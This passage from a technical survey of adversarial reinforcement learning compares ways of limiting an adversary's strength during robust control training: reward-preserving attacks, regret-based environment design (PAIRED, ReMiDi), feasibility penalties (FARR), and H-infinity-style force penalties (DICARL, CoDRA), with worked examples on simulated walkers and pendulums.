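The limit uses two values for each state s and action a. Q_nom(s,a) is the best return achievable after the action if there is no adversary, and Q_worst(s,a) is the best return achievable if the adversary does its worst within its cap. Q_att(s,a) is the best return achievable under the attack in question. The attack is *α-reward-preserving* if, for every state and action,

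Q_att(s,a) ≥ Q_worst(s,a) + α[Q_nom(s,a) − Q_worst(s,a)]

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the α in Tessler and colleagues' blended actions. At α = 0 the adversary can do as much harm as it is able to, and at α = 1 it is not allowed to do any.

Suppose an action is worth 100 without an adversary and 20 in the worst case. With α = 0.6, the floor is 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The adversary may use the largest perturbation strength that keeps the value at 68 or above, and this strength depends on how quickly the value falls as the perturbation gets stronger. Both states in the table have the same floor, but the value falls five times faster in the fragile one.

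| Perturbation strength | Value in the fragile state | Value in the forgiving state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 68 | 93.6 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 68 |
| 0.5 (the cap) | 20 | 20 |

The adversary may use a strength of 0.2 in the forgiving state but only 0.04 in the fragile one.

The floor also depends on whether a fallen walker can get up. If it can earn 150 without an adversary and 3 in the worst case, the floor is 91.2, so the adversary has to leave it a real chance of standing up. If the walker can't get up, its value is 3 with or without an adversary, so the floor is also 3 and the adversary may attack at full strength. The rule still restricts the pushes that would put a walker in that state, since they lower its value from something high to nearly the worst case.

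Such pushes are still possible, because the floor applies to an average. If staying up is worth 100 and falling is worth 20, the adversary can cause a fall with 40 percent probability and leave the value at exactly 68. The 40 percent applies to the rest of the episode, not to each step, because the value already accounts for all later attacks.

A floor on the best achievable return keeps the task solvable, but an agent may still not be able to learn it. The three values apply to an agent that has already adapted to the attack. A beginner may fall every time under an attack that a skilled walker survives 60 percent of the time, and it learns little if it always falls.

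### Trading nominal return against safety

If the adversary pushes every value down to its floor, the agent in effect maximises

αQ_nom(s,a) + (1 − α)Q_worst(s,a)

Suppose a shortcut is worth 100 without an adversary and 20 in the worst case, while a detour is worth 90 without one and 50 in the worst case. If the value without an adversary has weight α = 0.6 and the worst case has the rest, the shortcut scores 68 and the detour 74, so the agent takes the detour. At α = 0.8, the scores are 84 and 82, so it takes the shortcut.

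In general, the agent prefers the safer action if it raises the worst-case return by more than α/(1 − α) times the amount it lowers the nominal return. For each point of nominal return lost, the worst-case return must rise by more than 1 point at α = 0.5, 1.5 points at α = 0.6, and 9 points at α = 0.9. The detour raises the worst-case return by 30 points and lowers the nominal return by 10, so the agent takes it if α/(1 − α) is below 3, which means α is below 0.75.

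Schott and colleagues' exact condition includes a correction, because a single attack can't always bring every action down to its floor at once. The correction shrinks to zero as the cap on perturbation strength does, but they warn that it can be large in dangerous areas, where small changes in the attack have big effects. Knowing the exchange rate would also be most useful in those areas.

They also prove that the policy gradient vanishes if the worst attack can destroy all reward, bringing every action in every state to the same value, say 0. The tipping walker's two actions, swinging the leg and locking the knee, would then both be worth 0. A reward-preserving adversary with α = 0.6 leaves them at 60 percent of their nominal values of 230 and 90, which is 138 and 54, so the gap between them shrinks from 140 to 84 but does not disappear.

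Because all values shrink by the same factor, the agent keeps its learning signal, but the best policy under attack is the same as the best policy without an adversary. The agent can learn robustness from this adversary only if the worst case hurts some actions more than others. The experimenter therefore still has to choose a sensible cap, although a poor choice does less damage than it would in ordinary adversarial training.

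### Choosing the strength with a critic

In a small grid with known dynamics, a program can compute Q_nom and Q_worst first and then tune the strengths. Schott and colleagues start the strength at the cap for every state and action, lower it where the value falls below its floor, and raise it elsewhere. They update the values faster than the strengths. This method converges only to a locally stable solution, which may not be the best one.

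A simulated robot has too many states for that. Schott and colleagues split the attack into a *direction*, which an existing attack method supplies, and a *magnitude*, which is the perturbation strength. For attacks on observations, the direction comes from a gradient: the program computes which small change to the observation would make the policy pick the action that the critic rates lowest. The new part is a critic that takes the strength η as an input and estimates the return that follows an attack of that strength. At each step, the program does the following:

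1. It estimates the return under no attack and under constant attack at the cap, and computes the floor from these two numbers.
2. It tries 40 candidate strengths. They start at the cap, and each is 0.75 times the one before, so most of them are very small.
3. It selects the largest candidate, η*, whose estimated return stays at or above the floor.
4. It draws the actual strength at random from an exponential distribution that exceeds η* with a small probability ε.

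Two separate networks supply the estimates. The first gives the two ends of the range in step 1, on the assumption that the attack strength stays constant for the rest of the episode. The second is used to evaluate the candidates in step 3, on the assumption that later attacks also respect the floor.

The definition requires the returns of an optimal policy, which are unknown during training. Schott and colleagues instead use a *reference policy*, a slowly updated copy of the protagonist. The adversary may use an attack if the reference policy would still get its α share of the return. Because the stored steps come from the protagonist rather than the reference policy, the method weights each step by how likely the reference policy was to choose the same action.

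This substitution seems risky at the start of training. An untrained agent might score 5 without an attack and 3 under the strongest one. The floor at α = 0.6 is then 4.2, and an error of one point in the critic can move the permitted strength from almost zero to the cap. Schott and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by starting with a trained agent, but they warn that an inaccurate critic can make the attacks collapse to zero or jump to the cap at every step. The agent may then lose its robustness or even its original skill.

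The random draw in step 4 makes the attacks much milder than the floor requires. The exponential distribution has mean η*/ln(1/ε), so at ε = 0.01 the average attack is about a fifth of the selected limit, η*. One attack in ten exceeds half the limit, and one in a hundred exceeds the limit. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this is more cautious than using η* directly, and suggest lowering α to compensate. But α then becomes a setting to tune and no longer measures the share of return that the attacks preserve.

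The method draws attack strengths at random because the critic has to be trained on the whole range, but very few of the draws are near the top. With a cap of 0.5 and η* = 0.2, an attack reaches the cap about once in 100,000 steps. In the fragile state from the table, where η* is 0.04, it practically never does. The worst-case estimate for that state therefore depends on what the network learned in other states, and an error in the estimate shifts the floor in the fragile states it is meant to protect.

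### Evidence from a simulated cheetah

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, with attacks on observations, a cap of 0.5 and three random seeds. They first attacked a frozen agent to check whether α controls the adversary as intended, and it did. As α fell, the average strength rose and the returns dropped.

They then continued training the agent under attack with different values of α. All these agents still performed well without attacks. At a test strength of 0.2, agents trained with α between roughly 0.5 and 0.8 did better than those trained with milder or harsher attacks. Over the whole range of test strengths, the best α was around 0.6 to 0.7, though the exact value is unreliable with only three seeds.

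Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly near that strength, and training at a large fixed strength ruined their performance when there was no attack. Agents trained with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and the cap coped with a wider range. The best reward-preserving agent scored higher than these agents, both with and without attacks.

This advantage may not come from choosing the strength state by state. Uniform draws have an average strength of 0.25, whereas if ε is 0.01, the reward-preserving adversary averages at most about 0.11, even if it could use the full cap in every state. Its weak attacks are also far more common than its strong ones. A fairer baseline would draw strengths from the same distribution but assign them to states at random. If that worked equally well, the critic would be unnecessary.

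The choice of robot is another weakness. HalfCheetah episodes run for a fixed number of steps even if the cheetah falls over, whereas Hopper and Walker2D episodes normally end when the robot falls. The cheetah task therefore has no equivalent of falling off the bridge. Schott and colleagues describe a version of the algorithm for attacks on the dynamics, such as pushes, but leave testing it with neural networks to future work. The experiments therefore support the method as a way of training against a range of observation errors, but provide little evidence about whether it keeps a walker out of unrecoverable states.

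### Rewarding the adversary for regret

Other researchers keep the task solvable by changing what the adversary maximises over a whole environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed PAIRED, in which the adversary builds an environment, such as a maze, and two agents try to solve it. One is the protagonist. The other, the *antagonist*, is on the adversary's side. The adversary and the antagonist both receive

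regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

Strictly, *regret* is the gap between the best possible return and the protagonist's return, but here the antagonist's return replaces the best possible one. In a maze without an exit, both agents score 0, so the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest in mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions score higher, the easiest of these mazes gives the most reward, because the antagonist scores highest there. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes to keep getting rewarded.

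To reduce noise, PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return over several attempts and the protagonist's average. This has a side effect that connects it to the learnability score, p(1 − p). Suppose a solved maze pays 1, both agents solve it with probability p, and the antagonist has two attempts. The antagonist's best result averages 1 − (1 − p)², and the expected regret is

1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

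Even when the antagonist is no better than the protagonist, the adversary earns the most reward for mazes that the agents solve about half the time. With four attempts, the reward peaks at a success rate of about 37 percent.

In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the adversary placed walls, the goal and the agent on a grid, and the agent saw only its surroundings. They then tested the trained agents on mazes designed by a person. PAIRED agents solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and one called Maze in 18 percent. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return succeeded in 10 percent and 0 percent of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither maze. Each figure comes from five seeds with ten trials each, so the 18 percent is nine successes out of fifty, but PAIRED agents did best in both mazes.

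Dennis and colleagues' experiment with a one-legged hopper comes closer to robust adversarial training. The adversary applied torques to the joints, and its strength rose over 300 iterations until it equalled the agent's. The ordinary adversary then drove the hopper's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary made the task harder but not impossible. When the researchers changed the hopper's mass and friction afterwards, the PAIRED agent did better than the agent trained against the ordinary adversary.

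This experiment is better evidence of lost learning than Pan and colleagues' remark about their car, because it includes a learning curve and a separate test. An agent that was still improving but losing to a strong opponent should have done reasonably well without that opponent, and this one didn't. But the experiment doesn't show whether the learning signal was absent or the updates were unstable, and either could keep the reward at zero.

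### Problems with regret

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If neither agent has learned to solve a difficult maze, the adversary gets no reward for building it, just as if the maze had no exit, so it may never build it. Training three learners at once is also unstable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that carefully tuning the entropy bonus was crucial and allowed PAIRED to match the best methods of the time.

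Many later methods do without an antagonist. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes. *Positive value loss* scores a level by averaging, over an episode, the amounts by which the agent does better than its critic predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo* uses the agent's highest return so far on a level as the estimate of the best possible return. If the agent has never solved the level, that estimate comes from a failed attempt, so this score doesn't distinguish an unsolved level from an impossible one either. Both substitutes also correlate poorly with learnability, so *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) picks its levels by p(1 − p) instead.

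Better estimates would not remove a deeper problem, which *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls *regret stagnation*. In the paper's example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong side. The best it can do is guess, for an average of 0, while an agent that knew the side would get 1. The regret in each T-maze is therefore 1, and training cannot lower it. There are also ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9, where regret is at most 0.9 but training would reduce it. An adversary that maximises regret ends up alternating between the two T-mazes and never shows the agent an ordinary maze.

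Pushes can have the same effect. Suppose a walker can survive a hard push from the left or the right only if it leans the correct way beforehand, and it can't tell which push is coming. An agent that knew the direction in advance could survive either push, so the regret is high. The adversary can keep knocking the walker over by choosing the direction at random, and the walker can't learn anything from these pushes.

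Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret yields an agent that succeeds in every solvable environment, provided that successes and failures differ clearly enough in reward and that a single policy can succeed in all of these environments. No such policy exists for the T-mazes or the random shoves, so the guarantee does not apply there.

Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy, ReMiDi, that works in rounds. It first trains an agent on the levels with the highest regret. Then it fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels, removes those levels from the adversary's choices, and plays the regret game again on the rest. They prove that each round keeps the earlier guarantee and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. In their experiments, agents stalled under ordinary regret training but kept learning under ReMiDi. The proofs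 cover finite problems, and the method must determine whether the agent's observations so far could have come from an earlier level, which is much easier in a maze than for a walker with continuous sensor readings.

### Penalising infeasible environments

Maximising regret may not suit an engineer who wants a robot to survive the hardest conditions it could plausibly meet. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) introduces FARR, a method that keeps the ordinary zero-sum game except that it excludes impossible conditions. The experimenter picks a return λ, and a condition is *feasible* if some policy trained for it can reach an average return of at least λ. The adversary receives a large penalty C if it picks an infeasible condition, and otherwise receives the negative of the protagonist's return.

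The three objectives can lead to three different choices. In this invented example, the adversary picks one of four patterns of pushes, with λ = 100 and C = 500:

| Pushes | Best achievable return | Protagonist's return | Ordinary adversary's reward | Regret adversary's reward | FARR adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 300 | 290 | −290 | 10 | −290 |
| Hard | 250 | 60 | −60 | 190 | −60 |
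| Barely survivable | 110 | 40 | −40 | 70 | −40 |
| Certain fall | 5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | −500 |

The ordinary adversary picks the push that is certain to cause a fall. The regret adversary picks the hard pushes, where the protagonist has the most to gain. The FARR adversary picks the barely survivable pushes, because they are the most damaging ones that a good agent could withstand. A reward-preserving limit with α = 0.6, a nominal value of 300 and a worst case of 5 sets the floor at 182. This rules out the barely survivable pushes, so the adversary would choose the hard ones.

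Lanier and colleagues illustrate the harm of infeasible conditions with a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of which is locked. The robot can't see which cabinet holds the bowl, and it is penalized for a failed attempt. An ordinary adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the robot learns never to try. An adversary that is penalized for infeasible conditions puts the bowl in the cabinet that is unlocked but hard to reach, and the robot learns always to try.

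The FARR paper compared the objectives in a grid called Lava World, where the agent stands on a small platform in a sea of lava and looks for a hidden goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, every goal in the lava is infeasible. The ordinary adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in at once, because it would lose 15 points that way and 20 by searching in vain. Random goals had the same effect because most squares are lava. FARR's agent learned to search the platform and had the best worst-case return over the feasible goals.

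The regret adversary still placed some goals in the lava, even though regret is supposed to discourage impossible tasks. Impossible tasks have zero regret only if every policy does equally badly on them. When the goal is in the lava, the best policy is to jump in immediately and lose about 15, while an agent that searches until the episode ends loses 20, so the searching agent has a regret of about 5.

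Lanier and colleagues also trained a cheetah, a hopper and a walker. The adversary chose two numbers that set the distribution of horizontal forces on the robot's torso, and some choices made the task virtually impossible. For each robot, they tested three values of λ and measured the worst return over all feasible force distributions. Training against the ordinary adversary consistently failed, while FARR did well in all nine settings. Training with regret did about as well as FARR in only two settings, and training with random forces did so in one. However, this test measures exactly the quantity that FARR optimises, whereas Dennis and colleagues designed regret to produce broadly capable agents. The results are therefore better evidence that FARR meets its own goal than that it is better in general.

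FARR needs a lot of computation because it tests whether a condition is feasible by training a separate agent on it. Each round adds three random conditions and trains an agent for each, in addition to the new protagonist. To check the results, Lanier and colleagues divided the two force parameters into a grid of 121 combinations and trained seven agents on each, or 847 training runs per robot. The adversary is also limited to choosing among conditions that random search has found. This works with two parameters, but random search would rarely find a well-timed sequence of pushes.

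The FARR adversary searches for conditions in which the protagonist does as badly as possible. These often lie just inside the feasible set, where even an expert barely reaches the threshold λ and a beginner may never succeed. Lanier and colleagues reduce this problem by training each protagonist on a mixture of conditions, but FARR, like the floor in reward-preserving attacks, guarantees only that a solution exists.

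### When nobody knows what is feasible

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning which conditions are feasible while training the agent. The agent's only goal is to avoid failure for the whole episode. If the set of conditions includes an impossible one, such as a car entering a snowstorm too fast to keep its grip, every policy fails in the worst case, so the robust objective can't rank the policies.

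Their method, feasibility-guided exploration, relies on the fact that in a deterministic simulator, a single success proves that a condition is feasible, while a failure may only mean that the current policy is poor. The method therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of conditions that some earlier policy has survived, which are always labelled feasible, and fresh attempts by the current policy, which are labelled by their outcome. Suppose the first source makes up 80 percent of the mixture, and a certain condition is equally common in both sources. Even if the current policy fails there every time, the classifier learns to predict a feasibility of 0.8. For an impossible condition, it learns to predict 0, since no policy ever survives it.

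The classifier also learns 0 for a feasible condition that no policy has survived yet, so it can't distinguish that condition from an impossible one. To address this, So and colleagues train on a mix of conditions that the agent has never survived, in case some of them are possible, conditions that it once survived but now handles badly, and conditions from the original distribution. On difficult starting conditions in MuJoCo tasks, their policies stayed safe in over 50 percent more cases than those of the best existing method.

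The asymmetry is weaker against a learned adversary. In the work of So and colleagues, the conditions stay fixed for the episode, and the same policy always gets the same result. But if an adversary draws its pushes at random, one success may be luck.

Judging a whole environment at once also leaves the bridge problem partly unsolved. Suppose the adversary sets a single wind strength for a route that includes both open ground and the bridge. FARR can rule out any wind that makes the bridge impassable, but the agent then never trains in strong wind on open ground. An adversary that changes its force at every step, like the one in Dennis and colleagues' hopper experiment, could in principle learn to ease off on the bridge, because it earns no regret when both agents fall. But it would have to learn this from the returns of whole episodes, whereas a reward-preserving adversary has a separate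 limit for each state.

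## Charging the adversary for the size of its disturbance

Robust control, the branch of engineering that RARL comes from, has an older way to make attack strength vary by state. It applies the same penalty for force in every state, so the adversary pushes only where the damage outweighs the penalty.

### From a ratio to a price

*H-infinity control* limits how much a system can amplify a disturbance. Let wₜ be the disturbance at step t and zₜ the error that the controller should keep small, such as a robot's lean. The *energy* of either signal is the sum of its squares over time. An H-infinity controller guarantees that, for every possible disturbance,

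Σ‖zₜ‖² ≤ κ Σ‖wₜ‖²

if the system starts at its target state. With κ = 4, pushes with a total energy of 3 can cause errors with a total energy of at most 12. The square root of the smallest κ that works is the system's *L₂ gain*.

Moving the right-hand side to the left turns the guarantee into a game. The adversary tries to maximise Σ(‖zₜ‖² − κ‖wₜ‖²), and the guarantee holds if this sum can never exceed zero. The bound κ is now a penalty per unit of squared force. Lowering it makes the adversary stronger and the guarantee tighter.

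Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this game into reinforcement learning in 2000. Suppose that a force w changes the state at a rate gw, and that V′ is the slope of the protagonist's value, meaning how fast the value changes as the state changes. The adversary then minimises κw² + V′gw. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = −gV′/(2κ)

so the force is proportional to the slope. With g = 1 and κ = 50, the adversary pushes with a force of 0.1 where the slope is 10 and with a force of 1 where it is 100. For a walker, the slope might be 10 when it stands firmly and 100 when it is about to tip over. On the floor the value is flat, so the slope and the force are both zero. A neural network can learn the same pattern from its own return without this formula. The result resembles the behaviour of the adversary that pays for KL divergence, but an adversary that pays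 for force also works in a deterministic simulator.

Morimoto and Doya tested the idea on a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. They trained a standard controller and a robust one with a 1 kg pendulum and a friction coefficient of 0.01. The standard controller needed fewer swings under those conditions, but only the robust one got the pendulum upright when the weight rose to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3. These were single example runs, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably.

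### When force is too cheap

Morimoto and Doya note that the game has no suitable solution if the price is too low. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, derive the threshold for linear systems with quadratic costs. In one dimension, let y be the next state before the adversary pushes, and let Px² be the future cost from state x. The adversary chooses a push δ to maximise

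P(y + δ)² − κδ²

and the best choice is δ = Py/(κ − P). With P = 2 and a price of 10, the push is a quarter of y. At a price of 2.5 it would be four times y if P stayed the same. At a price below 2, each extra unit of push brings in more than it costs, and the adversary has no finite best response. This is what went wrong in Zhang, Hu and Başar's example, in which the state grew without limit although the adversary was paying for its force.

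In this linear system, the adversary pushes harder as the state moves further from balance, because the damage keeps growing too. The adversary leaves a fallen walker alone only because a fall limits the damage.

Lee and colleagues also show that, for any limit on the average squared disturbance, a search over penalty weights finds the one at which the adversary exactly reaches that limit. The limit may be easier to choose than the weight, since an engineer can more easily estimate how strong the wind will be than decide how heavily to penalize its force. When the weight is high, their upper bound on the nominal performance lost by the robust controller falls roughly with the inverse square of the weight, so doubling the weight cuts the bound to about a quarter.

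### Fragile postures are cheap to attack

Penalizing the adversary for the size of its pushes changes which falls it causes. When upright, the standing robot from the inverted pendulum model can survive a push of up to 0.31 m/s by shifting its weight all the way to its toes. Suppose the adversary receives a reward of 100 for a fall and a penalty of 2,000v² for a push of speed v. It then gains from toppling the robot only if the push is slower than 0.22 m/s, which is too slow to topple the robot when it is upright.

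If the robot has so far learned to shift its weight only 5 cm forward, a push of 0.16 m/s is enough to topple it. The adversary is charged 51 for this push, and a harder push would raise the charge without adding damage. The robot could have survived by shifting its weight a few millimetres further, so it can learn from this fall. Once it can shift its weight by a little over 7 cm, the charge for toppling it exceeds what the adversary gains from the fall. Until then, the charge keeps the pushes only slightly stronger than the robot can withstand.

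The result is worse when the robot is leaning forward by 8 cm. Every push above 0.06 m/s then makes it fall, whatever it does, and the adversary's penalty for such a push is only about 8. The penalty would have to be about 13 times higher to make the push unprofitable. With that penalty, the adversary would never try to topple an upright robot with a push above 0.06 m/s, and the robot can survive a push of that size by shifting its weight 2 cm.

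A single penalty rate on force therefore has the same weakness as a single cap on force. It discourages pushes while the robot is on the floor and needlessly hard pushes while it is steady. But it encourages the adversary to push when the robot is in a fragile posture, where a little force does a lot of damage. RACER's penalty on dangerous states has the opposite effect.

### Paying the adversary to stay below the maximum

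*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) used a cruder penalty. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes while an adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to 20 percent of their maximum values. In the zero-sum version, the adversary almost always did best at full strength. As a result, they saw the car drive too cautiously, overfit to an adversary that always did the same thing, or fail to recover from early failures and keep performing poorly.

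To remedy this, they gave the adversary 3 bonus points at each step for keeping its acceleration disturbance below the maximum and another 3 for doing the same with steering. They intended the bonus to keep disturbances weak early in training, when weak and strong ones do similar harm to a poor driver. As the car improved, the adversary would have to give up some of the bonus to do any damage.

A disturbance at 99 percent of the maximum earns the full bonus, so the bonus hardly penalizes force. It still has some effect because the adversary draws its disturbances from a Gaussian distribution, which it must center well below the maximum to keep most draws under that limit.

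The bonus may have worked mainly by discouraging the adversary from causing crashes. The car's reward is at most 3.5 per step, and a crash gives it −5 and ends the episode. A zero-sum adversary facing a perfect driver therefore loses 3.5 at every step until it causes a crash, which gives it 5. With the full bonus, the adversary gains at least 2.5 at every step that the car stays on the road. An episode can last 200 steps, so an adversary that caused an early crash would give up far more reward than it gained.

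The bonus made the car robust only when Ma and colleagues combined it with *neural fictitious self-play*, in which each player trains against the average of the other's past behaviour. The agent trained this way never crashed under heavy-tailed random disturbances or in a test against a fresh adversary. Most of the other adversarially trained agents, including those trained with RARL, were less safe and less efficient than an agent trained without an adversary. Ma and colleagues suspect that the adversary had become too strong for the car to recover from.

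*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Tian and colleagues, 2019) presents an early deep-learning version of the force penalty. The adversary maximises the cost minus a multiple of ‖w‖, without squaring it. Under a quadratic penalty, the first small push adds almost no penalty, so the adversary always pushes a little wherever the value has a slope. Under the unsquared penalty, every newton adds the same amount, so the adversary stays still unless the damage per newton exceeds that amount.

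### Limiting the damage per unit of force

Zhai and colleagues, who had warned that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller, built H-infinity control into training as a constraint. Their method, DICARL, uses a *dissipation inequality*:

F(s′) − F(s) ≤ ½(λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖)

F(s) works like stored energy. It is never negative, and r is the signal that the controller should keep small. The inequality limits how much energy one push can add. Adding it up over an episode gives

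Σ‖r‖ ≤ λ²Σ‖w‖ + 2F(s₀)

so a condition on single steps guarantees a bound on the whole episode, with λ² in the role of κ.

Zhai and colleagues subtract a penalty from both players' objectives. The penalty is a multiple of

F(s′) − F(s) + ½(‖r‖ − λ²‖w‖)

Force has a minus sign in DICARL's penalty, so for a given amount of damage, *more* force lowers the penalty. Penalizing the adversary for force would do the opposite. DICARL's penalty is largest when a small push does great harm, as it does to the leaning robot. In principle, it therefore discourages the attacks that penalizing force encourages.

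The theorem's guarantee does not apply to the trained system. The theorem requires F to be nonnegative and to stay within fixed multiples of r. In practice, Zhai and colleagues train F to match estimated advantages, which average zero and so are often negative. Also, r is an error in the inequality, but the algorithm uses the task's reward instead, which should be large. The penalty is better understood as a heuristic whose value has to be shown in experiments.

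In those experiments, Zhai and colleagues changed the masses of two body parts, which gave 100 combinations per robot, and counted the combinations in which a policy failed in less than 2 percent of episodes. They averaged the counts over seven seeds:

| Task | Trained alone | RARL | Trained on random masses | DICARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Double pendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 | 33.3 | 44.1 |
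| Cheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 22.0 | 38.4 |

DICARL beat RARL on all four tasks, and on three it also beat training directly on the test masses. The gain was largest on the hopper.

A second experiment tested the effect of overly strong adversaries more directly. Zhai and colleagues raised the cap on the adversary's force from 1.3 to 5.8 and retrained the agents at each level. On both pendulums, RARL's performance collapsed once the cap passed a certain point, because the adversary could always prevent success. DICARL tolerated stronger adversaries. On the cheetah, which is hard to destabilise, the cap made no significant difference to either method. Results on the hopper fluctuated, perhaps because the direction of a push matters more there than its size.

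They also flew a real quadcopter with a DICARL controller trained only in simulation. Its average error was smaller than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32), but larger in yaw (0.07 against 0.05).

In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) put a similar limit on the ratio of cost to force when they trained a four-legged robot. Their adversary sees the robot's state, so it can time its pushes, which isn't possible when forces are drawn from a fixed distribution. They tested the resulting controllers on a real robot and also trained it to walk on its hind legs.

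### CoDRA

A disturbance penalty that suits a skilled protagonist may be far too low for a beginner. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, therefore adjusted the penalty during training. Their adversary maximised the cost minus η²‖w‖², where w is the disturbance and η is a weight updated online. They applied the method to a quadrotor in wind.

Their next method, CoDRA, has no explicit price. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, go back to the ratio that H-infinity control starts from and optimise it directly. Let J₁ be the expected discounted cost, which the protagonist wants to keep low, and J₂ the expected discounted sum of the adversary's squared forces. The objective is

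min_π max_ν J₁/J₂

Ratios are awkward to differentiate, so Lee and Lee take the logarithm, ln J₁ − ln J₂. This leaves the best choices unchanged because the logarithm always increases, but it requires both quantities to be positive. With θ for the protagonist's parameters and φ for the adversary's, the gradients are

- protagonist: ∇_θ J₁ / J₁
- adversary: ∇_φ J₁ / J₁ − ∇_φ J₂ / J₂

The protagonist uses gradient descent on its objective, and the adversary uses gradient ascent on its own. The protagonist's gradient is the ordinary cost-minimisation gradient, rescaled by the current cost. This rescaling probably makes little difference, since the Adam optimiser also rescales gradients, so almost everything new in CoDRA is in the adversary's objective.

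The protagonist's formula also ignores how J₂ depends on the protagonist, which influences the states that occur and therefore the adversary's state-dependent force. A complete gradient would reward the protagonist for reaching states where the adversary pushes harder. Leaving that term out seems sensible, but it means the two players are not playing exactly the ratio game.

Multiplying the adversary's gradient by J₁ gives

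∇_φ J₁ − (J₁/J₂) ∇_φ J₂

which is the gradient of an adversary that pays a price of J₁/J₂ per unit of squared force. CoDRA therefore sets the price by itself. If the cost is 20 and the squared force adds up to 4, the price is 5. When the protagonist improves and the cost falls to 8, the price falls to 2. A struggling beginner makes force expensive, and a skilled protagonist makes it cheap. The price also adapts to the units, so multiplying all costs by ten leaves the balance between the two terms unchanged.

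To compute these gradients, CoDRA extends *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution. One critic estimates the future cost from the state, the protagonist's action and the push. The other estimates the future squared force from the state and the push. CoDRA averages each critic's estimates over a batch from the replay buffer, adds 1 to each average, and uses the results in place of J₁ and J₂ in the denominators. The penalty per unit of squared force is therefore the same for every state in the batch. Any difference in force between states comes from the adversary's policy, which learns from the critics where a push does the most damage.

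### What the ratio rewards

Doubling the force quadruples J₂, so it raises the ratio only if the cost J₁ more than quadruples. This discourages brute force, but the ratio is flawed for small forces because it grows without bound as the force shrinks to zero. J₂ vanishes, while J₁ stays positive even without any disturbance because a good controller still makes small errors and uses some effort.

An invented example with a pendulum shows the effect. A force of 1 makes the pendulum wobble, and a force of 2 is enough to topple it. For simplicity, J₂ is the square of the force.

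| Force | Cost J₁ | J₁/J₂ | (J₁ + 1)/(J₂ + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | unbounded | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 201 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 19 | 4.75 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 31 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The ratio rises from 1 to 2, where the cost grows more than sixfold, and falls from 2 to 4, where the cost less than doubles. But the raw ratio is highest for an adversary that barely pushes, and a protagonist can't learn much from that.

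The offset of 1 fixes this. The last column shows the ratio that an adversary with the offset effectively maximises. This ratio is finite at zero force and is now highest at a force of 2.

The offset also weakens the pull towards zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant force w has a J₂ of about 100w². The table shows how strongly the second term of the gradient pulls the force down:

| Constant force | Pull without offset | Pull with offset |
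|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

The offset makes the pull toward zero fade once the force drops below about 0.1, so even modest damage can outweigh the pull. Without the offset, the pull grows as the force shrinks, and a weak adversary soon stops pushing.

Two problems remain. In the pendulum example, as the adversary increases its force from near zero, the ratio first falls from 3 to 2 before rising to its peak at 4, so gradient steps may leave the adversary stuck at zero. The offset also makes the ratio depend on units again, since 1 is large compared with a J₂ measured in small forces and negligible compared with one measured in large forces.

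Maximizing the ratio doesn't always lead to moderate force, either. If the cost is 2 + 5w² and J₂ is w², the ratio with the offset rises steadily with w, so the adversary pushes as hard as its cap allows. If the cost is 2 + 2w², the ratio falls steadily and the adversary does nothing. The adversary settles on a moderate force only where the damage levels off, as it does after a fall. The experimenter therefore still has to choose a reasonable cap.

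### CoDRA on two pendulums

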